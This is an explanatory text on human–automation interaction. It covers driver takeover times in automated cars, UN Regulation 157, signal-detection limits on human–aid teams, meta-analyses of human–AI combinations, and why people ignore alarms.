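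A review by de Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014), *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, compared manual driving with adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving. Adaptive cruise control manages only the speed and the distance to the car ahead. In highly automated driving, the car also steers, and the driver doesn't have to watch the road all the time. On a scale from 0 to 100, drivers rated their workload at 43.5 for manual driving, 38.6 with adaptive cruise control and 22.7 with high automation. With high automation, they also completed 2.6 times as many tasks on a screen in the car as when driving manually.

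Drivers' awareness depended on how they used this spare capacity. With either kind of automation, they could be more aware than in manual driving if the experimenters told them to look for objects around the car or gave them a reason to. They became less aware if they did something unrelated to driving. So automation doesn't always reduce awareness, but it makes the road easier to neglect.

Level 2 automation is awkward because it takes over the steering but still requires the driver to watch. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants. Overall, workload was about the same as in manual driving, perhaps because supervising the car replaces the effort of controlling it. But drivers looked away from the road more, by about half a standard deviation, which is a medium-sized difference.

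Drivers also did more side tasks, such as using a phone, but this result came mainly from three groups of participants in simulators. The studies on real roads found no significant increase, perhaps because drivers are more careful when a crash could hurt them. Vasta and Biondi found signs of publication bias, the tendency for journals to favor positive results, in the studies of workload and side tasks, but not in those of where drivers looked. Their firmest finding is therefore that drivers glanced away from the road more.

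### From a takeover request to the first action

Suppose a level 3 car is travelling at 120 kilometres per hour while its driver reads a message on their phone. The car detects roadworks that it can't handle and sounds a takeover request. Before acting, the driver has to hear and understand the alert, look up at the road, and decide whether to brake, steer or carry on. They also have to put down the phone and get their hands to the wheel and their feet to the pedals. Some of these steps overlap, since a driver can reach for the wheel while still working out what is wrong.

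Researchers may time when the driver's gaze moves, when it reaches the road and when the hands reach the wheel. The most common measure is takeover time, which runs from the request, or from a visible hazard if there is no request, to the driver's first intervention. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in simulators. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, during which the car in the example would travel about 90 metres. Averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In an earlier review of 25 studies, Eriksson and Stanton found a similar overall figure of 2.96 seconds.

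The table gives differences that Zhang and colleagues found between conditions within the same study.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time | Five or fewer studies? |
|---|---|---|
| More time available before the deadline | 1.35 seconds longer | No |
| Driver was using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds longer | No |
| Driver's eyes were closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds longer | Yes |
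| Other traffic was present | 0.49 seconds longer | Yes |
| Driver was doing a visual task with hands free | 0.29 seconds longer | No |
| Driver had already taken over once | 1.00 second shorter | No |
| Alert used sound instead of only a visual signal | 1.41 seconds shorter | Yes |
| Alert used vibration instead of only a visual signal | 1.41 seconds shorter | Yes |

Holding the phone affects takeover time more than reading does, probably because drivers have to put it down. Drivers also respond faster when they have less time. In the review by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers with three seconds to respond took over after 1.14 seconds on average, and those with seven seconds took 3.04. The 19.79-second average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. Takeover time therefore depends partly on when drivers choose to act, as well as on how quickly they can.

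The faster second attempt suggests that experiments may make drivers look better prepared than they are. A participant who has just practised a takeover knows what the alert sounds like and may expect another. A driver who hasn't heard the alert in months is more like a participant on the first attempt, and may be even slower.

The degree of automation seems to matter too. Average takeover time was 2.14 seconds at level 2 and 2.80 seconds at level 3 and above. A difference remained after the researchers allowed for urgency, visual tasks and handheld devices. The comparison is mostly between different studies, so other differences between them could explain the result, but slower takeover at higher levels is consistent with the lumberjack effect.

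A designer shouldn't plan around the average time. In conditions where drivers were slower on average, their times also varied more. Martens and Zhang (2020) warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers may take much longer than average, and that the collisions happen in those slow cases.

### Reacting before understanding

Takeover time ends when the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button, so it doesn't measure whether that action was right. The driver in the example might brake after two seconds without having seen the lorry close behind, and would need more time to check the mirrors, judge the gap in the next lane and decide whether to move over.

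Some of the data suggest this. Average takeover time was 2.66 seconds in studies where drivers had to choose between braking and steering, and 3.43 seconds where they only had to keep the car steady on a straight road. If takeover time included the time needed to understand the situation, the harder choice should usually have taken longer. The harder scenarios were also more urgent, which probably made people act sooner, perhaps before they had finished deciding.

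Reviews that consider how well drivers take over give longer times. Zhang and colleagues cite Radlmayr and Bengler's review of 11 studies, which concluded that drivers with more time took over more slowly but better, and that less than seven seconds was too little for a fully distracted driver. Walch and colleagues, who reviewed 17 studies, thought ten seconds seemed adequate. Neither figure directly measures when awareness returns, and a complicated junction surely takes longer to understand than an empty road. Still, a designer who allowed three seconds because drivers react in about three seconds would leave them almost no time to understand what they were reacting to.

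### The time that vehicle rules allow

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep themselves in lane at up to 130 kilometres per hour, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation. When the car asks the driver to take over, it must keep driving and make the alert more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car may begin a manoeuvre to stop once at least ten seconds have passed since the request.

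If a handover is predictable, for instance at a motorway exit, the car must alert the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop by itself before that point. If the cause is unforeseeable, such as a load falling from a truck, the car must alert the driver as soon as it detects the problem. It must also brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent. This makes a slow response less dangerous than in many experiments, where the participant had to act in time to avoid an obstacle.

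The ten seconds are well above the average reaction time of under three seconds, and match what Walch and colleagues considered adequate. The regulation also addresses some of the causes of delay. The car must monitor whether the driver is available, using signs such as blinking and head movement, and must switch off films or games on its own screens when it issues a takeover request. It can't switch off a phone in the driver's hand, which added more than a second to reaction times in the experiments.

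Before handing control to a driver who has simply taken hold of the wheel, the car must confirm that the driver is attentive. It can check that they are looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or moving their head as they would to drive. These checks are sensible, but a driver can look at the road without yet having understood what is happening there.

The ten-second minimum does not apply after a severe failure of the car or its automated system, when the stopping manoeuvre may begin at once. The car may also be unable to meet the regulation's other requirements, though it must still aim for a safe handover. The driver may therefore have the least time and the least help from the car when the fault is most serious.

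The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that a UN agency announced the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June, which are due to take effect in January 2027. The FIA, the international motoring federation, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility shouldn't pass to the user while the automated system is driving. It also wants countries to agree on a clear role for the "fallback user", the person who may have to take over.

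Drivers of level 2 cars don't get the ten seconds to take over that Regulation No. 157 provides, because they are already supposed to be watching the road. If the car drifts out of its lane while the driver is glancing at a phone, the driver has only until the car hits something to react, and may get no request to take over.

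## When does a person plus a machine beat either alone?

An operator with a decision aid often does better than the same operator without one, but the pair may not do better than the aid alone. Researchers can calculate the best performance the two could achieve together using signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions from uncertain evidence.

### Sensitivity and the decision threshold

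Suppose the radar operator from the earlier example forms an overall impression of how threatening each contact looks. Attackers usually look more threatening than airliners, but not always. In the theory, these impressions form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for harmless contacts and one for threats. Sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations.

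An operator with a d′ of 0 can only guess. If threats and harmless contacts are equally common and the operator doesn't lean towards either answer, a d′ of 1 means being right 69% of the time, 2 means 84% and 3 means 93%. Researchers can work out d′ from two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The hypothetical classifier in the first section caught 90% of threats and raised false alarms on about 5% of harmless contacts, so its d′ is about 2.9.

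The operator also needs a threshold for how strong an impression must be before they treat a contact as a threat. As with the classifier's alarm threshold, lowering it reduces misses but increases false alarms, and leaves d′ unchanged.

At the best threshold, acting and not acting have the same expected cost. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected cost of acting is the chance that the contact is harmless multiplied by the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost of not acting is the chance that it is a threat multiplied by the cost of a miss. Those chances depend on how common threats are and on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a threat gives this impression than a harmless contact does. Setting the two costs equal gives the likelihood ratio at the best threshold, β:

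β = (chance of a harmless contact ÷ chance of a threat) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Measured from the point halfway between the two curves, the threshold is ln β ÷ d′, where ln is the natural logarithm. The best threshold is therefore higher when threats are rare and lower when misses are much worse than false alarms. If one contact in 100 is a threat and a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the two effects cancel and the best threshold is exactly halfway.

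### How an alert should move the threshold

A decision aid's output is evidence about whether there is a threat, so operators should need less evidence of their own to act after an alert and more when the aid is silent. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) calculates how much less or more in an example where the person and the aid both have a d′ of 1. Threats and harmless contacts are equally common, and a false alarm is half as bad as a miss. Without the aid, β is 0.5 and the operator's best threshold is ln 0.5, or −0.693.

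The aid in the example has its own threshold at −0.3, so it alerts on 79% of threats and 42% of harmless contacts. An alert is 1.87 times as likely for a threat as for a harmless contact, so after an alert the operator should divide β by 1.87, which moves their threshold to −1.321. Silence is 2.73 times as likely for a harmless contact as for a threat, so after silence they should multiply β by 2.73, which moves their threshold to 0.313. The percentages in the table follow from these thresholds.

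| | Best threshold | Threats the operator acts on | Harmless contacts the operator acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the aid | −0.693 | 88% | 58% |
| After an alert | −1.321 | 97% | 79% |
| After silence | 0.313 | 57% | 21% |
| With the aid, overall | | 88% | 45% |

The operator with the aid catches the same share of threats and acts on fewer harmless contacts. They still dismiss some alerts and act on some contacts the aid didn't flag, because their own evidence sometimes outweighs the aid's. The factors 1.87 and 2.73 depend only on how good the aid is and where its designer set its threshold. A skilled operator and a beginner should therefore make the same adjustment to β, even if their errors have different consequences.

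### The most a pair can gain

With these thresholds the pair has a d′ of about 1.3. It could reach 1.41, the square root of 1² + 1², if the aid passed on the strength of its evidence instead of only an alert or silence. Meyer and Kuchar computed the best result for many combinations of person and aid, and found a formula that comes close to all of them:

d′ of the pair = √(dH² + dA² − 0.3 · dH · dA)

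The person's sensitivity is dH and the aid's is dA. The last term roughly represents the information lost when the aid reduces its evidence to yes or no. The table shows three of the computed cases.

| Person's d′ | Aid's d′ | Best possible pair | Gain over the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | about 1.08 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1 | about 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 2 | about 2.06 | 0.06 |

The gain is largest between equals because, when they disagree, either one may have the stronger evidence on a given contact. If the aid is much better, the operator should overrule it only when their own evidence is extreme, and a weak detector rarely has extreme evidence that is also right. When misses and false alarms are equally bad and threats are as common as non-threats, two equals who are each right 69% of the time can reach 74% together. Adding the same operator to an aid with a d′ of 2 raises accuracy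 only from 84.1% to 84.8%, which might not justify paying for the operator.

Even this small gain requires the operator to give the aid exactly the right weight. An operator who moves their threshold only half as far as they should would be right about 82% of the time, which is worse than the aid alone. When the aid is much weaker than the operator, the risk is that the operator trusts it too much, which lowers the pair's accuracy towards the aid's. When the two are equally accurate, weighting the aid wrongly does less harm, because an operator who ignores it completely or copies it completely still does as well as either one alone.

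These figures are upper limits, because Meyer and Kuchar assume that the person and the aid have independent information, so when one misjudges a contact, the other is no more likely to do so. That might be roughly true if the operator watches the contact's movements and the classifier analyses its radio emissions. If they work from the same radar echo, both may misjudge a flock of birds. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found signs of shared errors in ten datasets that included skin cancer diagnosis and fake videos. When one person had correctly disagreed with the AI, a second person who judged the same case without seeing the AI's answer made the AI's mistake about half the time.

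The formula also assumes that the aid gives only a yes or a no. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows mathematically that a less accurate AI can help a person more than a more accurate one if its stated confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones, because the person then knows when to overrule it. The formula doesn't count effort either. An aid that doesn't improve accuracy may still be worth having if it lets the operator spend less time on each contact.

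### What people do with a good aid

In experiments, people usually move their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) asked students and other adults whether images of blue and orange dots contained more blue or more orange. The split was 52% to 48%, so the difference was hard to see. An aid with a d′ of 3 gave its answer first, and the researchers told participants that it was right 93% of the time.

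The aid raised participants' d′ by about half a point in each of three experiments. But on average they would have done better still if the more sensitive of the two, participant or aid, had decided every case, which for most participants would have meant copying the aid. In the third experiment, this difference was slightly too uncertain to count as established. In two of the experiments, the aid also gave a confidence figure showing how strong its evidence was. This should have helped a lot, but participants did no better with it than without it. So the advantage that *Beyond Accuracy* calculates may not appear unless people learn how to use the confidence figure.

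*Leaving money on the table* (2025) describes a similar experiment with 127 participants, who fell furthest below the best possible performance when the aid was most reliable and the task was hardest, which is when the aid could have helped them most. The shortfall also appears outside dot-counting tasks. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that in a face-matching experiment, the average aided person did worse than the algorithm alone.

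An aid tends to help weaker operators more. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, novices had an average d′ of about 1.3 and certified airport screeners about 2.3. An aid that marked suspicious bags improved the novices' detection but not the screeners'. The difference between the two groups' gains fell just short of statistical significance, but the formula would predict it for an aid of middling quality.

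### How much the person contributes

If a good aid leaves a sensible operator with little to add, the operator may have the final say on every contact and still have little influence on what happens. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure this. They ask how uncertain an observer would be about the final action, and how much of that uncertainty would remain once the observer knew what the machine had signalled. The remaining share is the person's causal responsibility:

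Responsibility = H(action, given the machine's signal) ÷ H(action)

H is entropy, which quantifies uncertainty in information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. The measure is 0 if the operator always does what the label suggests, because the label alone is then enough to predict the action, and 1 if the operator ignores the label.

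For example, suppose a classifier labels half of all contacts as threats, and the operator follows the label 90% of the time, whichever label it gives. The observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty and has 0.47 bits left after seeing the label, so the operator's share is 47%. If the operator follows the label 97% of the time, the share falls to 19%.

Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a weapon that classifies targets but lets the operator overrule it. They assume the operator knows how good the classifier is, wants the same results as its designers and makes the best use of all the information. When the classifier's d′ is more than double the operator's, the operator's share is below 20%, and when it is more than triple, the share is close to zero. The model gives the same result whether the weapon needs the operator's approval or fires unless they veto it, because these arrangements differ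 only when the operator runs out of time, and the model leaves out time.

The calculation is a good argument against policies that require a human in the loop and nothing more. A navy could meet such a requirement with an operator who almost never changes the outcome, and then blame that operator when something goes wrong.

A high score isn't always better, though, because the measure captures a person's influence, which is one part of responsibility, but not whether that influence was useful. An operator who overruled a good classifier at random would score well while only adding errors. A careful operator who would have reached the same answers without the classifier might score badly, since the measure counts only what the person adds beyond the machine's signal.

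In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the model on 60 students who played quality inspectors. The items appeared as rectangles, and defective ones were longer on average than intact ones. A red or green light showed how an aid had classified the item. The researchers made the task easier or harder by changing how much the two sets of lengths overlapped.

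| Person's d′ | Aid's d′ | Best responsibility | Actual responsibility | Best d′ of the pair | Actual d′ of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The pair did better than either member alone only when the two were equal. When a weak inspector had a strong aid, the inspector should have contributed 12% but contributed 46%, and the pair was less sensitive than the aid alone. The figures for the people assume perfect judgment of length, so misjudging the rectangles may explain some of the shortfall. But anyone with the better aid could have reached a sensitivity of 2.3 by following its light.

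The original measure averages over many decisions, so it is of limited use to an investigator looking at one accident. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) add two measures for a single event. The first estimates how much the person's own information, rather than the machine's, shaped what they had reason to believe. The second rates how reasonable their action was given everything they knew at the time. By these measures, an operator who followed a false label from a normally very accurate classifier could be found to have contributed little and acted reasonably.

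### Results from hundreds of experiments

Most experiments with decision aids compare people with and without the aid, so they can't show whether the aid would have done better alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments that had measured the person, the AI and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and gave 370 separate results. To pool results from different tasks, they expressed each one as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

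Combinations of a person and a machine beat people alone by 0.64, a medium to large difference. They did 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone, with an uncertainty range from 0.07 to 0.39. This second comparison is a little harsh on the combinations because the better member was chosen after the scores were known, so its score may be partly luck, but luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

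The average combines two opposite results. When the AI was better than the people, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. When the people were better, it improved on their results alone by 0.46. The signal detection model predicts that a weaker partner adds little, whether that partner is the person or the AI, so it doesn't explain this large a difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision, so a strong AI depended on a weaker person to recognise when it was right.

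Some evidence already suggested that the result might not last. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken separately, showed no overall gain or loss. The 2024 analysis also covered mainly older kinds of AI, such as classifiers, and very few systems that generate text or images.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the numbers. By 26 October, the analysis included 1,955 results from 420 papers.

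| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

Generative AI hasn't changed the main finding. Without the most unusual experiments, the combination's loss against the better of the person or machine alone is smaller, but still 0.20. The gain over people alone is less certain than its narrow range suggests, because smaller studies reported larger gains, which may be a sign of publication bias. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. A second AI model checked further samples and found no wrong numbers in the extracted results it checked.

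The update weakens one hopeful result from 2024. The 2024 analysis found that when people outperformed the AI, combining the two gave a clear gain over people alone. In the newer studies, combinations beat people by a wide margin only when the AI was stronger. Explanations from the AI made no difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the newer studies they were associated with larger gains over people alone. Both of the update's findings come from comparing different experiments, so other features of those experiments may be responsible.

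For many employers, the relevant comparison is between people working with a machine and people working alone. The Swedish breast screening trial made this kind of comparison, and a hospital that can't legally let software diagnose patients by itself can still use the result.

### Where combinations have won

One of the clearest gains from combining people and AI in the 2024 analysis came from an experiment in which people identified birds in photographs. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and the two together 90%. The same researchers used the same design for spotting fake hotel reviews, and the AI was again right 73% of the time. People alone were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, and the combination reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. In both tasks, some participants also saw descriptions of how accurate the AI was on that type of case,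 which gave them more information than a plain alert would.

Conversation may help as well. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in dialogue with a language model. Alone, people answered 55.5% of questions correctly, GPT-4o 71% and Llama-3.1-8B 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points and working with Llama by 16, so each pairing was more accurate than either the person or the model alone. People improved even on questions that the model couldn't answer by itself, so they weren't just copying its answers.

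Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an older dataset in which 1,621 people received an AI's answer and explanation but couldn't reply. People with this advice did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. The contrast suggests that dialogue changes what the pair can do, perhaps because a person can ask the model to go over a step again or supply something it missed. The formula for two detectors doesn't cover such exchanges, because it applies only when each detector forms its evidence separately. But the two datasets differ in their tasks and models, so dialogue may not be the only cause. Both language models are also much less capable than current ones, and a person probably has less to add to a model that can answer nearly all such questions alone.

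People whose messages showed more awareness of what information the AI might have or misinterpret gained more from working with it, but were no better at solving problems alone. An employer who chooses people to supervise an AI by how well they work alone may therefore overlook some of the best candidates.

Dividing the job into parts is also promising. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis gave people and AI separate subtasks in advance, too few to support a firm conclusion. In the 2026 update, some division of labour was associated with better results, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the two did better alone. On the warship, the classifier could label the tracks while the operator hailed the doubtful aircraft by radio. The operator would then add information the classifier doesn't have, rather than a second and possibly worse opinion about the same radar echo.

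## Why do people ignore alarms that are right?

Even when an alarm is accurate, most of its warnings can be false if the hazard it looks for is rare. Suppose an alarm catches 99% of hazards and sounds falsely in 5% of safe cases, and one case in a thousand is hazardous. On average, 100,000 cases would produce 99 correct warnings and 4,995 false ones, so only about 2% of the warnings would be correct.

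| | Hazard | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 99 | 4,995 | 5,094 |
| Alarm is silent | 1 | 94,905 | 94,906 |

Only 99 of the 5,094 alarms are true, a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 1.9%. The general formula is:

PPV = (h × p) ÷ (h × p + f × (1 − p))

Here h is the hit rate, f is the false alarm rate, and p is the base rate, the share of cases that are hazardous. When hazards are rare, f matters far more than h. Catching every hazard would raise the PPV only to about 2%. For half the alarms to be true, false alarms would have to fall from 4,995 to 99, a rate of about 0.1%.

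A designer could achieve this by raising the alarm's threshold, but the alarm would then catch only about 79% of hazards, on the usual assumption that readings with and without a hazard follow bell curves of equal width. Keeping the 99% hit rate would require a much better detector, with a d′ of about 5.4 instead of 4.0.

*Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) cites earlier findings that 86% to 99% of alerts from clinical monitoring systems were false.

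### When ignoring an alarm makes sense

Someone who hears an alarm can act on it, ignore it or check it first. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a University of Michigan dissertation, sets out a rule for choosing, which Schuler's adviser Jessie Yang proposed. It assumes that a check always reveals the truth. Checking is then better than ignoring when:

PPV > cost of a check ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

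Suppose catching a real hazard is worth 1,000 units more than missing it, and each check uses 30 units. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 3% of alarms are true. In the example, only 99 of the 5,094 alarms are true, or about 2%, so the operator should ignore them. Checking them all would use about 153,000 units and save 99,000. But if the operator ignores them, nobody responds to the 99 real hazards. If catching a hazard were worth ten times as much, the break-even point would fall to 0.3%, and the operator should check every alarm.

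An operator who ignores a real alarm may therefore be following a policy that was right about 50 times for each time it was wrong. An investigator who looks only at the accident sees someone who dismissed a correct warning. Ignoring alarms may also suit the operator better than it suits everyone else. A nurse who checks a monitor loses time needed for other patients, while the patient on the monitor suffers most of the harm if a real alarm is ignored.

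### The cry-wolf effect

After many false alarms, people respond more slowly to new ones or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Schuler pooled 22 studies in which people used an imperfect aid while doing another task. For every 10-percentage-point rise in the share of alarms that were correct (the positive predictive value, or PPV), the share people obeyed without checking rose by about 7 points, and the share they checked fell by about 5 points. The figure for checking comes from only three studies.

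People are much less likely to ignore alarms when they can check them. In experiments by Manzey and colleagues that simulated a chemical plant's control room, between 10% and 90% of alarms were true. When participants couldn't check the alarms and half or fewer were true, many ignored nearly all of them. According to Schuler, this happened much less once participants could look at the raw data, even when looking took more effort. But when the researchers made the participants' other work more demanding, people began ignoring alarms again. An operator who dismisses alarms on a busy shift may therefore lack the time to check them, rather than believe they are false.

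False alarms can also delay people who do check. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked the eyes of 39 student pilots who flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched gauges for system failures. When an alert sounded during a target inspection, pilots took 4.5 seconds to look at the gauges with a perfect aid and 16 seconds with an aid that gave frequent false alarms. With the second aid, they also seemed to spend about 7 seconds longer reading the gauges before responding.

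Average response rates can hide very different habits. In some experiments, people seem to match probabilities, obeying about 70% of alarms if 70% are true. Someone with no other evidence would be right 58% of the time this way, compared with 70% for obeying every alarm. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, gave 41 students an aid whose alarms were true 70% of the time. Over 100 trials, the average share of alarms they obeyed without checking rose from 29% to 54%. By the last quarter, about 15 participants were obeying over 90% of alarms unchecked, and about as many were doing so less than 10% of the time. The second group included people who checked before responding, so they weren't necessarily ignoring the alarms. A manager who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that operators were gradually moving towards matching and that a typical operator obeyed about half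 the alarms.

### Do false alarms and misses have separate effects?

Joachim Meyer distinguishes between compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance, which is assuming all is well when it is silent. False alarms should therefore reduce compliance, because they give operators less reason to believe an alarm, while misses should reduce reliance, because they give operators less reason to trust silence. A radar operator tired of false "threat" labels might respond to them slowly, but would have no new reason to inspect unlabelled contacts.

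Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this on 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), a report that became a journal article in 2007. In 80 half-minute trials, participants used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that took mental arithmetic to read. They pressed a key if the gauge's value left the permitted range, which happened in half the trials. Three of the four groups had a voice alert for these failures. The alert was perfect for one group. For another, it gave 32 false alarms but missed no failures, and for the third, it missed 32 of the 40 failures but gave no false alarms. Participants knew which kind of error to expect.

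| | No alert | Perfect alert | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts that were true | – | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Time to report a failure, after an alert if there was one | 0.91 s | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Sensitivity to failures (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

As Meyer predicted, false alarms reduced compliance and misses didn't. The group that heard false alarms also detected failures less well than the group with no alert. But false alarms reduced reliance too. Before any alert sounded, this group kept the target centred less well than the group with the perfect alert, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge even though their alert never missed a failure.

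Each group had only eight people, and the aids made far more errors than most employers would tolerate. The group with false alarms also heard 72 alerts, while the group with misses heard eight, so the interruptions may have caused some of the harm. Dixon and colleagues suggest another explanation, that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and so lower people's trust in the whole system.

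In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tested that explanation by making both kinds of error equally noticeable. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images. Each time, they first saw a red cue for "threat" or a green one for "no threat", and afterwards they learned whether they had been right. They complied with the red cues about as much whether 75% or 95% of the green cues were correct. But when only 75% of the red cues were correct, they stopped relying on the green ones, although 90% of those were right. So the visibility of the errors can't fully explain the imbalance. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear missing a threat more than raising a false alarm, so any doubt about the system makes them look for themselves.

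An experiment by Gérard and Manzey is consistent with this. Schuler reports that people became about 25% less willing to follow alarms without checking them when the share of true alarms fell from 90% to 70%. Their reliance on silence without checking fell by the same amount after a smaller drop in how often silence was correct, from 98% to 93%.

More false alarms don't always make performance worse. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a tracking task while watching a display for aircraft that would come too close. In one experiment the alert made as many false alarms as misses, and in another it made four false alarms for every miss. The extra false alarms reduced compliance, but the pilots judged conflicts more accurately and tracked better, probably in part because the share of true alerts fell only slightly, from 78%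 to 72%, while misses fell from ten to four. That can't fully explain the result, because about three-quarters of alerts were also true in the drone experiment, where false alarms caused long delays. The drone pilots had to break off a demanding visual inspection to respond, which may have made them less willing to look.

Meyer's prediction seems to be half right. Misses have little effect on how people respond to alarms, but false alarms can weaken both compliance and reliance. If a designer accepts many false alarms so that operators can safely ignore the gauges, the operators may watch the gauges anyway.

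### How reliable does an aid have to be?

Researchers most often cite 70% as the reliability, or share of all cases an aid gets right, above which the aid improves people's performance. The figure comes from a 2007 synthesis by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon. They took 35 comparisons between aided and unaided people from 20 studies and scored each by whether the aid had made performance significantly better or worse. They then fitted a line relating these scores to the aids' reliability. The line crossed from harm to benefit at 70%, with an uncertainty range of 63% to 77%.

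Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the exercise for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether software that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show to more controllers. They dropped studies without a suitable unaided comparison, added three others, and used the size of each effect instead of whether it was statistically significant. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies, they estimated a break-even point of 65%, but with a much wider uncertainty range, from 39% to 72%.

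Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid did any harm. The same research group ran both, using similar tasks, and one was the experiment by Dixon and colleagues with the hard-to-read gauge. Without those two studies, there would be no break-even point to estimate. The 70% figure is a rough summary of a few laboratory tasks, so a designer shouldn't treat it as a general standard.

An aid that is 60% reliable can also help. In the drone experiment, both imperfect aids made four errors for every ten failures, which the researchers called 60% reliability. When pilots had little else to do, they responded to failures in just over 3 seconds with either aid, compared with about 7 seconds without one. When they were busy, the same aids did harm. Pilots without an aid noticed 92% of failures, but those whose aid gave frequent false alarms noticed only 42%. How much a poor aid helps or harms therefore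 depends on whether people have time to check it.

A more basic problem is that reliability counts every correct silence as a success. The alarm at the start of this section is right in 95% of cases, well above 70%, although 98% of its alarms are false. An alarm that never sounded would be right in 99.9% of cases. Rein and colleagues found that the aircraft software's reliability was above the 65% figure if they counted every pair of aircraft it had correctly left alone, but below even 39% if they counted none. They looked for a break-even PPV instead, but found no reliable link between PPV and how much an aid helped.

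Many of these experiments also made hazards common so that participants would see enough of them. The gauge failed in half of the trials, for example. If engineers put an equally sensitive alarm in a workplace where one case in a thousand is hazardous, a far larger share of its alarms will be false.

### Alarm floods

An alarm flood happens when alarms arrive faster than people can examine them. A single fault can start one in an industrial control room. If a cooling pump fails, the flow drops, the temperature and pressure rise, and equipment further down the line begins to shut down. Each of these events sets off its own alarm. All the alarms may be correct, but the operator needs to find the one that identifies the pump. If 100 alarms arrive in five minutes and each takes 20 seconds to examine, the operator can examine only 15 of them in that time, however much they trust the system.

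The numbers can be much larger in a security operations centre, where analysts watch an organisation's computer networks for attacks. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from one centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of these, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, corresponded to true attacks. At one minute per alert, an analyst would need 400 hours to check 24,000 alerts.

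About 27% of these alerts were attempted attacks that had failed, and 49% came from activity that correctly matched a detection rule but turned out to have a legitimate business reason. In both cases the rules arguably worked, but the analyst had nothing to do in response.

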